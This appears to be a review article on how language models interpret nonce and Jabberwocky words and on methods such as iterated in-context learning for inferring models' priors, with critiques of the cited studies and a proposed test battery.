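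A simpler test using only "bouba" and "kiki" gave misleading results. When asked whether a recording sounded round or pointed, MiniCPM-o-4.5 called "bouba" round 90% of the time, but it also called "kiki" round 84% of the time. Qwen3-Omni answered "round" on 89% of trials when that option came first and on 45% when it came second.

Gemini 3.5 Flash matched "bouba" and "kiki" to the expected shapes every time, which is better than people do, but its ratings of the 536 less famous words correlated with people's at only 0.39. Tsai and colleagues think it probably recognised the two words from text about the effect. If so, "bouba" and "kiki", like "wug", are now too familiar to serve as nonce words for testing such models. The four models that accept images rated shapes without words almost exactly as people did, so poor perception of shapes does not explain the weak results.

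### Why the results conflict

Chen and colleagues suggest tokenisation as one explanation, because it may split an informative letter sequence that fastText would use. They did not test this, and it cannot be the whole explanation. In Waal and Cassani's study, fastText predicted emotional tone worse than the token embeddings of every language model. Speech models that were given no spellings also agreed only weakly with people.

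They also suggest that the models had seen too little Italian. Minerva's result with two pseudowords fits this idea, but the result is fragile, and Minerva did worst when the options were real Italian words. The studies that found tone and sensory associations in embeddings all used English pseudowords. Running the forced-choice tasks in English would show how much of the gap is due to language.

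The difference between embeddings and answers probably also matters. A regression trained on thousands of rated words can extract a weak signal from the embeddings that the model does not use when it answers. Chen and colleagues ran Minerva on their own computers, so they could test this on the same items. If its embeddings predicted people's choices better than its answers did, the model would contain information that it was not using to answer.

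The tasks also differed in ways that could explain much of the gap between the Italian and Tubar results. GPT-4 had invented the Tubar words to suggest their meanings, whereas the Italian pseudowords had only faint associations, on which people often disagreed. The Italian experiments also used options balanced for length, which removed the cue that best predicted the models' success with Tubar. The Tubar prompt told models to think about how each word sounds before answering, while the Italian one allowed them to write only the chosen item. Researchers could separate these explanations by using Tubar words of equal length, and by letting GPT-4o write out its reasoning about "umalo" and "tallarni" before it chooses.

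## Working out meaning from sentences and from examples

The Italian forced-choice tasks presented nonce words without context. In a sentence, a nonce word has a grammatical role and other words around it, and the best recent models can use these to recover much of what a text is about. They do less well at inferring that speakers avoid a certain phrase, and at revising a conclusion after being given an exception.

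### Translating Jabberwocky text

*Jabberwocky text* keeps real grammar and function words but replaces content words with nonce words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) asked language models to translate such texts into ordinary English. They assigned the nonce words at random, so the words gave no hint of their meanings, unlike Carroll's "slithy".

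*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) describes a program that splits each content word in a text into a stem and an ending, replaces the stem with a pseudoword, and puts the ending back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". Articles, pronouns, prepositions, most auxiliary verbs, punctuation, capitals and numerals stay the same. A repeated word gets the same pseudoword each time.

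One passage was about how US federal law takes priority over state law. "If a state law conflicts with federal law" became "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint", and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated this clause back exactly. Its translation also correctly included federal courts stopping a state from enforcing a law about labels, but it had the labels on cigarettes instead of hearing aids.

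The passage came from the supplementary materials of a published paper, so the model may have seen it in training. However, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas never saw a model recover the hearing aids, which suggests that the models were reconstructing the text rather than recalling it.

They then replaced every content word in the passage with "BLANK", leaving clauses like "If a BLANK BLANK BLANKs with BLANK BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still produced a passage about federal law overriding state law. It named the right state, Massachusetts, but again wrote about cigarettes. The state may have been a lucky guess, because Massachusetts also had rules on cigarette advertising, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 2001.

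Two other texts were too recent to be in the training data. One was an ESPN sports report, tested on the day it appeared. The other was a Reddit post, a few days old, by someone who had eaten Dutch breakfast bacon ("ontbijtspek") raw and wondered whether that was safe. OpenAI's o3 translated the post twice, the second time with the real word "Netherlands" restored.

| Text | What the model recovered | What it replaced |
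|---|---|---|
| Legal passage | Federal law overrides conflicting state law | Hearing aids became cigarettes |
| Sports report | A football player had a very good season and is getting a one-year deal | The Steelers and Dolphins became the Giants and Eagles; years of "relative mediocrity" became "steady growth" |
| Reddit post | A shopper tried a food at home and can't find out whether it is safe | Dutch bacon became MSG, sold in the United States |
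| Reddit post with "Netherlands" | The food is a Dutch smoked meat, sold near the sandwich meats | Pork became beef |

Restoring one place name changed the whole translation of the Reddit post. In the first version, the shopper searched "Google and Wikipedia" for an answer. In the second, the shopper searched in English and Dutch, as in the original.

Some of the replacements matter more than others. Confusing two football teams does little harm to the sports report, but "steady growth" turns the writer's warning that the player had been mediocre for seven years into praise. The translation reads as smoothly here as it does where it is correct. The task required a full English text, so the model could hardly avoid inventing something.

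Models can also learn nonce words by trying them out. *The Gostak* is a text adventure game from 2001 in which nearly all the content words are invented. Without web access, models could not define these words. After ten minutes of play, one model correctly described a "dape" as a valid command, having repeatedly seen the message "That's not a dape I recognise". Many of its other definitions were too vague to be much use, such as "an action related to interaction with gitches".

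### Scores on 150 passages

Lupyan and Yang tested GPT-5.1 on 150 passages, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. The average similarity between the embeddings of an original and its translation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for a translation and a random passage of the same genre. The model had therefore recovered more than the typical content of the genre.

The comparison probably overstates how much meaning the model recovered. A translation tends to keep the function words, punctuation and numerals of its original, which a random passage does not share. A stricter baseline would keep these and replace the content words with unrelated ones.

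A translation can also score about 0.6 despite serious errors. For a sentence about an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture, the model's best translation described a young person playing near a path and scored 0.64. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that translations with the right gist but wrong details score about the same as some with the wrong gist but a few correct details.

Only the translation of *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen, was nearly perfect, at 0.99. But the model could also translate unseen text well. It scored 0.92 on an unpublished student essay and only 0.54 on a Wikipedia excerpt about the same topic. Over nine such pairs, texts from the training data averaged 0.69 and unpublished essays 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out an advantage of that size.

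The ability seems to depend on reasoning before answering. Base models could not do the task, and assistants without reasoning did it badly.

### How grammar narrows down meaning

Even a single sentence frame can give a clue to a nonce word's meaning. In 1957, Roger Brown showed children aged three to five a picture of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. Children who heard "sibbing" took it to mean the action, those who heard "a sib" an object, and those who heard "any sib" the material. Psychologists call this use of grammar to learn meanings *syntactic bootstrapping*, and *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) reports that language models show it too.

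A frame can also suggest a more specific meaning. People who read "He lorped it on the molp" tend to think of "put", because English speakers often use this pattern for moving something somewhere. But "lorped" could still mean "hung", "stacked" or "laid". If the previous sentence is "There was nowhere else to leave the car", "lorped" probably means "parked".

A whole passage offers many such clues, and Bayes' rule shows how weak clues can add up. Suppose the odds that a text is about American football start at 1 to 1,000, and the text contains ten independent clues, each twice as probable if it is. The clues multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so football is now about as likely as not. One such clue in the sports report was "88 plonges for 884 spelchs", which fits receptions and yards. Once the model has settled on football, that topic narrows down the other words. (Clues in real text overlap,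 so it takes more of them to have the same effect.)

Lupyan and Yang removed clues from passages to find out which ones matter. GPT-5.1's translations got worse when they removed auxiliary verbs, prepositions and auxiliaries together, most punctuation, or capitals and numerals. Passages with a higher share of function words were also easier to translate. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" didn't change the average score, even though it hid which words were repeated. But scores varied more, with some passages becoming unrecoverable and others easier.

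The model translated common words better than rare ones, and a word's frequency in English predicted the model's success better than how often the word appeared in the passage. We would expect this from a model that fills gaps with whatever is most common in such a context. It would also explain the cigarettes example, if people write about labels on cigarettes more often than labels on hearing aids.

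People can do some of this too. In a 2019 experiment by De Luca and Lupyan, adults read a 600-word children's story in Jabberwocky text once. When asked afterwards about "stronk", which stood for "cricket", 38% picked "an insect" from a list, compared with none of those who had not read the story. Nobody has yet given people and models the same translation task, so the size of the gap between them is unknown.

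### Separating structure from meaning

In 1957, Noam Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to argue that people can recognise a grammatical sentence even if it makes no sense. It is harder to tell whether language models also represent grammar separately from meaning, since the two usually go together in text. In early studies, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict sentence structure from a model's embeddings. When Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested such probes on Jabberwocky sentences in 2021, the probes did worse than on normal text, so they had partly relied on meaning.

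A common design now separates structure from meaning with four kinds of text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses real sentences (structure and meaning), Jabberwocky sentences (structure only), shuffled lists of real content words (meaning only) and shuffled lists of pseudowords (neither).

In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) looked for the parts of a model that handle grammar. They gave six open models ten labelled examples and asked whether a new sentence followed the same pattern. Some patterns followed ordinary grammar, as in "a woman reads a chapter". Others followed a counting rule that no human language uses, such as always making "doesn't" the fifth word. For each pattern, the researchers identified the 1%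 of neurons that most affected the answers. Ordinary patterns shared many of these neurons with each other and few with the counting patterns.

They then replaced every word, including words like "a", with a nonce word. Ordinary patterns in nonce words used many of the same neurons as ordinary patterns in English. Switching off the English neurons also lowered accuracy on the nonce sentences, which is good evidence that these neurons do not depend on familiar words.

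It is less clear whether the models respond to grammatical structure itself. The ungrammatical versions of ordinary sentences had the last two words swapped, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could detect these by checking which word comes last, and it could learn from the ten examples to do the same for nonce words. Accuracy on the nonce sentences was also closer to chance.

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested one piece of grammar more directly by teaching people and small models the invented verb "blorked" in active sentences only, then testing them on it in the passive. In the first experiment, the nouns before the verb in the active sentences all named white things and the nouns after it all named red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. A learner who understands the passive should still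 know that red things "have been blorked by" white things.

People did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones, whether or not they thought "blorked" meant something. All the models did worse on the passive. They also did worse on it when buildings "blorked" vehicles, a pattern that fits a few uncommon verbs such as "house". When people "blorked" drinks, as if the verb meant "drink" or "sip", BERT, Llama 3.2 1B and some versions of GPT-BERT did as well on the passive as on the active, or better. GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo 2 still did worse on the passive.

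Wilson and Frank conclude that the models generalise by treating a new verb like known verbs with a similar meaning, while people can rely on form alone. The conclusion is reasonable for these models, but the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters. The models also learned "blorked" through extra training, whereas a current assistant could read the examples in its prompt. The analysis also excluded the participants who did not learn the active pattern, about a quarter of the total.

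Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, challenged the view that language models rely only on surface regularities, such as which words tend to occur together. They tested larger models by describing invented languages without giving any examples. In one task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. GPT-4o used these pairs 57% of the time when told to write in a new language built from them. It was not just echoing the prompt, because it hardly used the pairs (a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs) when told to write an ordinary English story instead.

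However, a model could follow that instruction with little grasp of meaning, by stringing the listed pairs together. A translation task provides stronger evidence. Its prompt described the words and grammar of an invented language, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Some models still produced the exact answer, but others failed.

### Coercion and preemption

Speakers sometimes stretch a word's meaning to fit a sentence, which linguists call *coercion*. In "I drank the bottle", "the bottle" has to mean what was in it. Speakers also avoid some phrases that would make sense. For example, English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but not "the asleep cat". One proposed explanation is *statistical preemption*, in which listeners keep hearing phrases like "the cat that is asleep" where "the asleep cat" would have fit, and eventually infer that "the asleep cat" is not an option.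 *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* finds that models are better at coercion than at preemption when the words are new.

The coercion test used nonce nouns whose meaning could be worked out from short contexts. In one example, Jim rinsed a "glempkit", put it on the stove and corked it, so it must be a container, and he blended a "tropmir" with milk, so it must be a substance. The model then chose the more natural ending, "Then he sipped the glempkit" or "Then he chipped the tropmir". Two native speakers chose the ending where the container stands for its contents, such as "sipped the glempkit", 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B did so 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 75%, while five other models scored between 49% and 65%.

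This suggests that the two stronger models inferred what kind of thing a glempkit was. But they might score "sipped the" higher than "chipped the" whatever came before. Giving them the last sentences alone would show how much the context contributed.

The preemption test used invented adjectives that resemble "asleep", such as "asneld", and others that do not, such as "blelming". The question was whether "the asneld cat" is better or worse than "the cat that was asneld". The table shows how often people and the five models that chose directly between the two put the adjective before the noun. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, in which people produced the phrases themselves.

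| | Real, like "asleep" | Real, like "sleeping" | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, like "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

All five models put real adjectives like "asleep" before the noun less often than ones like "sleeping", although DeepSeek V4-Flash still put the "asleep" type there more than half the time. With invented adjectives, people still showed a difference of 26 percentage points, but no model showed one of more than 7.5 points in the same direction. GPT-5.4 showed a 10-point difference in the opposite direction, but that is only four items out of 40, too few to show that it prefers "the asneld cat".

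When asked directly, the models could nearly always tell which invented adjectives belonged with "asleep". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* therefore describes the models as recognising the category but failing to apply it. Recognising it may have been easy, though, because the adjectives in one group all began with "a".

A third test used verbs. English speakers say "sold her the document" but rarely "transported her the document". After reading contexts in which "blesp" meant something like "sell" and "brulm" something like "transport", GPT-5.4 chose sentences like "Sarah blesped her sister the document" 32.5% of the time and "Sarah brulmed her sister the document" 20% of the time. The difference was smaller than with real verbs (37.5% against 15%). GPT-4o-mini also kept most of its preference with the invented verbs, but the other models showed almost no preference or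 the opposite one. This restriction may be easier to extend to new words than an arbitrary one about adjectives, because the verbs differ in meaning.

The proposed explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote but never directly shows it what they avoided. A 2026 training experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this. The theory of preemption predicts that phrases like "made the rabbit disappear" teach learners not to say "disappeared the rabbit", so removing those phrases from the training data should make models more likely to accept the wrong form. When Wang and colleagues removed them, the models became less likely to accept it.

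### Overhypotheses and the shape bias

A child who learns that balls are round and blocks are square may also learn that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a generalisation about other generalisations an *overhypothesis*. This one leads to the *shape bias*, in which two- and three-year-olds who hear a new noun for an object usually extend it to objects of the same shape, not the same size or texture.

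Charles Kemp and colleagues described this mathematically in 2007. In their model, a number α expresses how much objects in the same category vary. The learner estimates α from familiar categories and applies it to new ones. After seeing *n* objects from a category, *k* of them with shape *s*, the learner predicts that the next one will have shape *s* with probability

P(s) = (k + α × β) / (n + α)

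where β is how common the shape is overall. Suppose there are ten equally common shapes, so that β is 0.1, and the learner has seen a single "zull". If α is 0.005, the next zull will have the same shape with a probability of 1.0005 / 1.005, or 99.6%. If α is 10, the probability is only 2 / 11, or 18%. Before the learner has seen any zull, each shape has a probability of 10% whatever α is.

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small Transformers learn such an overhypothesis from text. The training sentences followed patterns like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the three nonce adjectives gave the object's shape, colour and texture. Each of the 32 nouns kept the same shape word across sentences, while its colour and texture words varied. The models then chose between two shape words for each noun. They chose correctly 100%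 of the time for nouns from training and about 51% of the time for new nouns, where chance is 50%.

Cacioli interprets this as a failure to form the overhypothesis, but the main test cannot show that, because the models had no information about the shape of the new nouns. As the formula shows, even a perfect learner would have to guess without that information.

A second test was fairer because it gave the model one sentence about a new noun before asking about that noun. The average rank of the right shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the model was mostly repeating a shape word it had just seen.

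A simpler explanation than a missing overhypothesis is that the models couldn't tell the new nouns apart. Training had never changed these nouns' embeddings, and the models represented them all almost identically. A model that can't distinguish "zull" from another new noun can't apply what it has read about zulls. The plain tags in Oba and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem. The models were also tiny, with at most 26 million parameters, and learned from only a few sentence patterns. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a large language model has a shape bias.

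### Exceptions to rules about nonce categories

A learner also has to know when a generalisation stops applying. The *DERELAB* benchmark tests this in conversations about nonce categories. For example, the model might be told that members of a category normally have a certain property, asked whether a particular member has it, and then told that this member is an exception. After each new fact, the model answers whether the conclusion holds and, in many conversations, whether the fact strengthened or weakened it.

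Most models handled supporting facts much better than contrary ones. In conversations about default rules, GPT-5.1 was correct about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its "yes" answer, but only 3.5% of the time when the fact undermined it. It did better on categories that inherit properties from larger ones, where the gap was 25 percentage points. *DERELAB* calls this confirmation bias, but has no human results for comparison. The paper also used only nonce names in the main tests, so the results don't show whether unfamiliar words made the task harder.

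Some models correctly identified a fact as evidence against their answer but did not change the answer. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right conclusion only 20% of the time. This resembles the result for "asneld", where models could identify a category without applying its restriction.

The order of the questions can affect such labels. Qwen3-32B labelled 80% of the contrary facts correctly when it first had to say whether the conclusion held, and 41% when it had to give the label first.

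Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering reduced its gap on default rules from 67 percentage points to less than one. Reasoning does not always have this effect. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points on the same task, though its gap on inherited properties was close to zero.

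## Inferring a model's priors from its responses

Suppose we ask an assistant many times whether a "drasket" is a tool or an animal, and it answers "tool" 73% of the time. The model's prior for tools might not be 0.73, because other factors may also influence its answers, such as the rhyme with "basket" or a habit of picking the first option.

Cheng and colleagues, who recovered models' preferences among cipher shifts, separate the two influences in an equation:

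observed log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence from the prompt + noise

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 73% corresponds to about 1. A model with prior log-odds of 1 and no other influences would give this result. So would a model with an even prior (log-odds of 0) if the rhyme added 1, or a model whose prior favours animals (log-odds of −1, or 27% for tools) if the rhyme and the order of the options added 1 each. A single percentage isn't enough to determine which of these models we have.

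Cheng and colleagues used random strings so that the evidence term would be the same for every shift, but this doesn't remove a model's answering habits. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. A general tendency to answer 3 would produce the same result. Asking which letter "a" becomes, instead of asking for a number, would help distinguish these explanations.

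Different priors can also produce the same answer even when nothing else influences it. In the shape-bias example, learners that disagreed about how much objects with the same name vary gave the same answers before seeing a "zull" and very different ones afterwards. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) make this point about any outcome with two values, where a learner's beliefs about the underlying rate can be identified from a sequence of predictions but not from a single one.

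Summary scores can hide such differences too. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people, using only questions that the context does not answer. The options are a stereotyped answer, an answer that goes against the stereotype, and "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but it gave "unknown" a low probability on disability questions and a probability above 50% on religion questions.

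Researchers can narrow down a model's possible priors by feeding its answers back to it in a chain, adding examples to the prompt one at a time, or fitting several explicit learners to the same answers, as Hofmann and colleagues did with rule-based and analogical ones.

### Why an iterated chain settles on the prior

In *iterated learning*, each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced. Researchers first used it to model how languages change over generations. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, showed that if all the learners share the same prior and each samples a hypothesis from its posterior, the chain settles on that prior.

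At each step of the chain, the current hypothesis *h* generates data *d* with probability P(d | h). The next learner sees only *d* and samples a new hypothesis *h′* with probability P(h′ | d).

Suppose we run many chains, and their current hypotheses happen to be distributed like the prior. The data they generate then have the probabilities

Σ P(h) × P(d | h) = P(d), summing over all hypotheses

and the probability that the next hypothesis is *h′* is

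Σ P(d) × P(h′ | d) = Σ P(d, h′) = P(h′), summing over all data

The new hypotheses therefore have the same distribution as the old ones, so once the chains match the prior, they continue to match it. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chains don't run in a fixed cycle, they will also approach the prior from any starting point.

For example, let A be the hypothesis that a drasket is a tool and B that it is an animal, with P(A) = 0.8. The data consist of one sentence about a drasket, which either mentions somebody holding it (1) or doesn't (0). Let P(1 | A) = 0.9 and P(1 | B) = 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors

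P(A | 1) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06) ≈ 0.923

P(A | 0) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14) ≈ 0.364

A chain at A generates a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1, so we can work out how often the next learner chooses A:

A to A: 0.9 × 0.923 + 0.1 × 0.364 ≈ 0.867

B to A: 0.3 × 0.923 + 0.7 × 0.364 ≈ 0.532

The share of chains at A stops changing when as many leave A as arrive there. This happens when the share is 0.532 / (0.133 + 0.532) = 0.8, which equals the prior. If every chain starts at B, the share at A is about 53% after one step, 71% after two, 77% after three and 79% after four.

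### Iterated in-context learning with GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, introduced a version of this method for language models. One model plays all the learners, and each prompt contains only the latest data. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he might reach. They then picked a random age between 1 and GPT-4's answer and used it as the man's current age in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at temperature 1.

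GPT-4's most common final answers for lifespans, film takings and four other everyday quantities matched those from earlier experiments with people, but the full distributions sometimes differed. For instance, people tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, while GPT-4's answers were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye, because the human results were available only as graphs.

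They tested the recovered priors more directly in a task about how strongly a protein affects a gene. They put each prior into a Bayesian model and used it to predict GPT-4's answers to further questions. When the protein switched the gene on, the predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein switched the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the recovered prior and 0.72 for the uniform prior, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger average error (0.27 against 0.26). This is weak support for the method, since the uniform prior did nearly as well.

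### What goes wrong if the model does not sample

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their method depends on GPT-4 answering as if it sampled from a posterior. Suppose the model instead always picks the more probable hypothesis in the drasket example. It then picks A after a 1 and B after a 0, so the chain moves from A to A with probability 0.9 and from B to A with probability 0.3. In the long run, the proportion of time the chain is at A is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.75.

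The result of 0.75 is close to the true prior of 0.8 only by coincidence, because any prior for A between 0.25 and 0.875 would lead to the same picks and the same result. A chain run at temperature 0 could therefore converge but reveal very little about the prior. The same could happen at temperature 1 if post-training has made the model nearly always give the same answer.

In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) suspect that something similar explains one of Zhu and Griffiths's results. Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and had it predict the number of heads in 100 more. They used its prediction to generate the next ten flips, then repeated the process. Most of these chains ended up near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 had a prior that coins are almost completely biased.

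A model that repeated the observed proportion would produce the same pattern. Given seven heads in ten flips, it would predict 70 in 100, and the next ten flips would vary around seven. Eventually, chance would produce ten heads or none, and the chain could never leave that state. A chain that started at seven heads would end at all heads 70% of the time. The final distribution would depend on the starting point and not on any prior.

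Cui and Yu therefore recommend running chains from different starting points. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point almost exactly as this explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended up around 50% heads from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B ended up towards the low end. When Cui and Yu repeated the lifespan task, every model reached a similar distribution from every start. They did not test the original GPT-4, so their explanation of its coin results is plausible but unconfirmed.

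A model can also pass this check without revealing a prior. GPT-4o ended near 100% heads from every starting point, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at 100%. Cui and Yu don't interpret this as a prior that coins always land heads.

More generally, convergence doesn't show that the model has a single prior. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) point out in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* that a chain can settle on one distribution even if the model's conditional probabilities contradict each other, provided that every value remains possible. That distribution is then a compromise between the model's incompatible beliefs.

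Chains of free text may not settle in the time available. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase or translate sentences. Some chains fell into a small recurring set of sentences, while others kept producing new ones. Temperature and the initial sentence affected how varied the output was. A chain of definitions of "drasket" could also fail to settle, so a short list of possible answers is safer.

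The researcher also has to generate the data with the probabilities that the model assumes. If the model assumes that people hold animals as often as tools, a mention of holding doesn't help it distinguish between the two, and the calculation above no longer applies.

Falck and colleagues tested the assumption that in-context learning is Bayesian. When a Bayesian learner generates more data from its own predictions, its forecast may change in any one run but should stay the same on average. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models roughly met this requirement when they generated 25 more, but more of them drifted when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The models were from the Llama 2 and GPT-4 generation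 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Adding examples: coin flips

Adding examples to a prompt shows how strong a model's expectation is. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used this method on small open models in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They first compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" after 50 different prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model favoured heads.

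Telling the models that a coin was biased changed their predictions little. Base models, which have had no post-training, generally gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, especially when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual flips worked better. Three flips clearly improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, although even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

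The researchers compared the models with a learner that keeps two running totals, α for heads and β for tails. Their starting values represent the prior. After each flip, the learner multiplies both totals by a discount factor γ and adds 1 to the total for the side that came up. Its estimate of the chance of heads is

P(heads) = α / (α + β)

If γ is 1, all flips count equally, as they should for a coin whose bias never changes. If γ is lower, older flips count for less. The best fit for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.88, which gives a flip about 28% of its original weight after ten more flips. For the instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, which leaves less than 0.1%. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B also had a lower γ than the base model (0.31 compared with 0.49), but the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B had a higher one (0.91 compared with 0.69).

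Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models erred mainly because of poor priors and updated much as a Bayesian would. I think this overstates how Bayesian a model with a γ of 0.47 is, since its predictions depend mostly on the last two or three flips. Discounting older flips is reasonable if the coin's bias might change, and in these trials it did, from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. But such a model also quickly discounts its prior, so its answers after several examples are weak evidence of what that prior was.

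The preference for heads may also have more to do with words than with coins. People usually say "heads or tails" in that order, and some of the models' tokenisers split "tails" into two tokens. If we called the sides of the coin by nonce words, such as "zull" and "blicket", and swapped the labels in half the prompts, we could distinguish a preference for one word from a preference for one side.

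### Fitting rival learners: functions

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to infer language models' priors over mathematical functions. They gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for the output at a new input. They compared the answers with the predictions of several *Gaussian processes*, statistical learners with an explicit prior over functions. The prior depends on a formula called a kernel, which determines how closely the outputs at nearby inputs are related. Some kernels make smooth curves more probable, and others jagged ones.

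For functions with one input, the models' answers were most probable under the most jagged kernel and least probable under the smoothest. For functions with three or four inputs, the answers were most probable under the smoothest kernel. At face value, the models' priors favour jagged functions of one variable and smooth functions of several.

However, the method did not reliably recover a known kernel when Akata and colleagues tested it on a Gaussian process instead of a language model. Even when the true kernel was smooth, the answers came out as more probable under a jagged one, because jagged kernels make less certain predictions and so allow for a wider range of answers. When the researchers corrected for this, the language models' answers became more probable under smoother kernels in some cases.

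The result for four inputs may also be weak evidence about the models. The average log-likelihood of an answer was about −0.88 under the most jagged kernel and −0.75 under the smoothest. With no examples, each of these Gaussian processes would assign a log-likelihood of about −0.92 to its most likely answer. The examples had therefore hardly narrowed the predictions, and the smoothest kernel may have scored highest only because its predictions were slightly narrower.

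After fine-tuning on smooth functions, the 8-billion-parameter model gave answers that were more probable under smooth kernels, and its errors fell. Post-training can therefore change the biases that such a test measures, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

Before fitting rival learners to a language model's answers, then, researchers should check that the analysis can identify simulated learners whose priors they know.

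### What a nonce word leaves familiar

In the question "Is a drasket a tool or an animal?", only "drasket" is unfamiliar, and even it is made of common English letter sequences. The article "a" shows that it is a countable noun. The two-option format is ordinary, and the model's training data contains a great deal about tools and animals.

Any of these could produce a preference for "tool", so a prior inferred from such questions may apply only to English-sounding, countable nouns in two-option questions. To find out which features matter, researchers have to change them one at a time.

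### Whether the results carry over

Unlike a nonce word, a rare word has a correct meaning, and the model may have learned something about it. A new domain, such as an unfamiliar branch of law, may use mostly familiar words for unfamiliar facts. An agent working with software it has never seen faces a new situation even if it knows every word on the screen. A result for nonce words could hold in one of these cases and not in the others.

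No one seems to have directly tested whether priors measured with nonce words predict behaviour in all these cases, and studies of other kinds of unfamiliar input give mixed results. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers that were more accurate on familiar kinds of data were usually also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds. The relationship was strong across many models and datasets, but weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images.

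In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied a question closer to ours, whether a language model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar data will do well on another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models to judge how two sentences are logically related, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. OPT 30B, fine-tuned on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a similar one but 49.7% on another, where chance was 50%.

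They also measured whether scores on two unfamiliar datasets rose and fell together during training, after removing the part of each score that accuracy on the training task could predict. Sometimes the scores moved together, and sometimes one rose as the other fell. The same pair of datasets could show opposite patterns in different models. The study covered only one task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, but its results are a good reason not to treat "generalisation" as a single ability that one test can measure.

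There is somewhat more reason to think that findings from nonce words apply to rare real words, because models' behaviour on non-existent concepts correlates with their behaviour on rare real ones. But that evidence concerns whether models invent facts, and a model could invent facts equally often in both cases while making different assumptions about what the words mean.

### A test battery

The following battery combines the designs above and is not an established test. It tests whether a model expects an unfamiliar English noun to name a tool or an animal, changing one feature at a time. The predictions assume that the model has a stable prior over meanings and updates it in a Bayesian way.

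| What changes | Versions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Pseudowords based on tool names, pseudowords based on animal names, and random letter strings | The share of "tool" answers is similar for all three |
| Context | No sentence, a neutral sentence, and sentences that favour a tool or an animal | A given sentence shifts the log-odds by about the same amount for every word |
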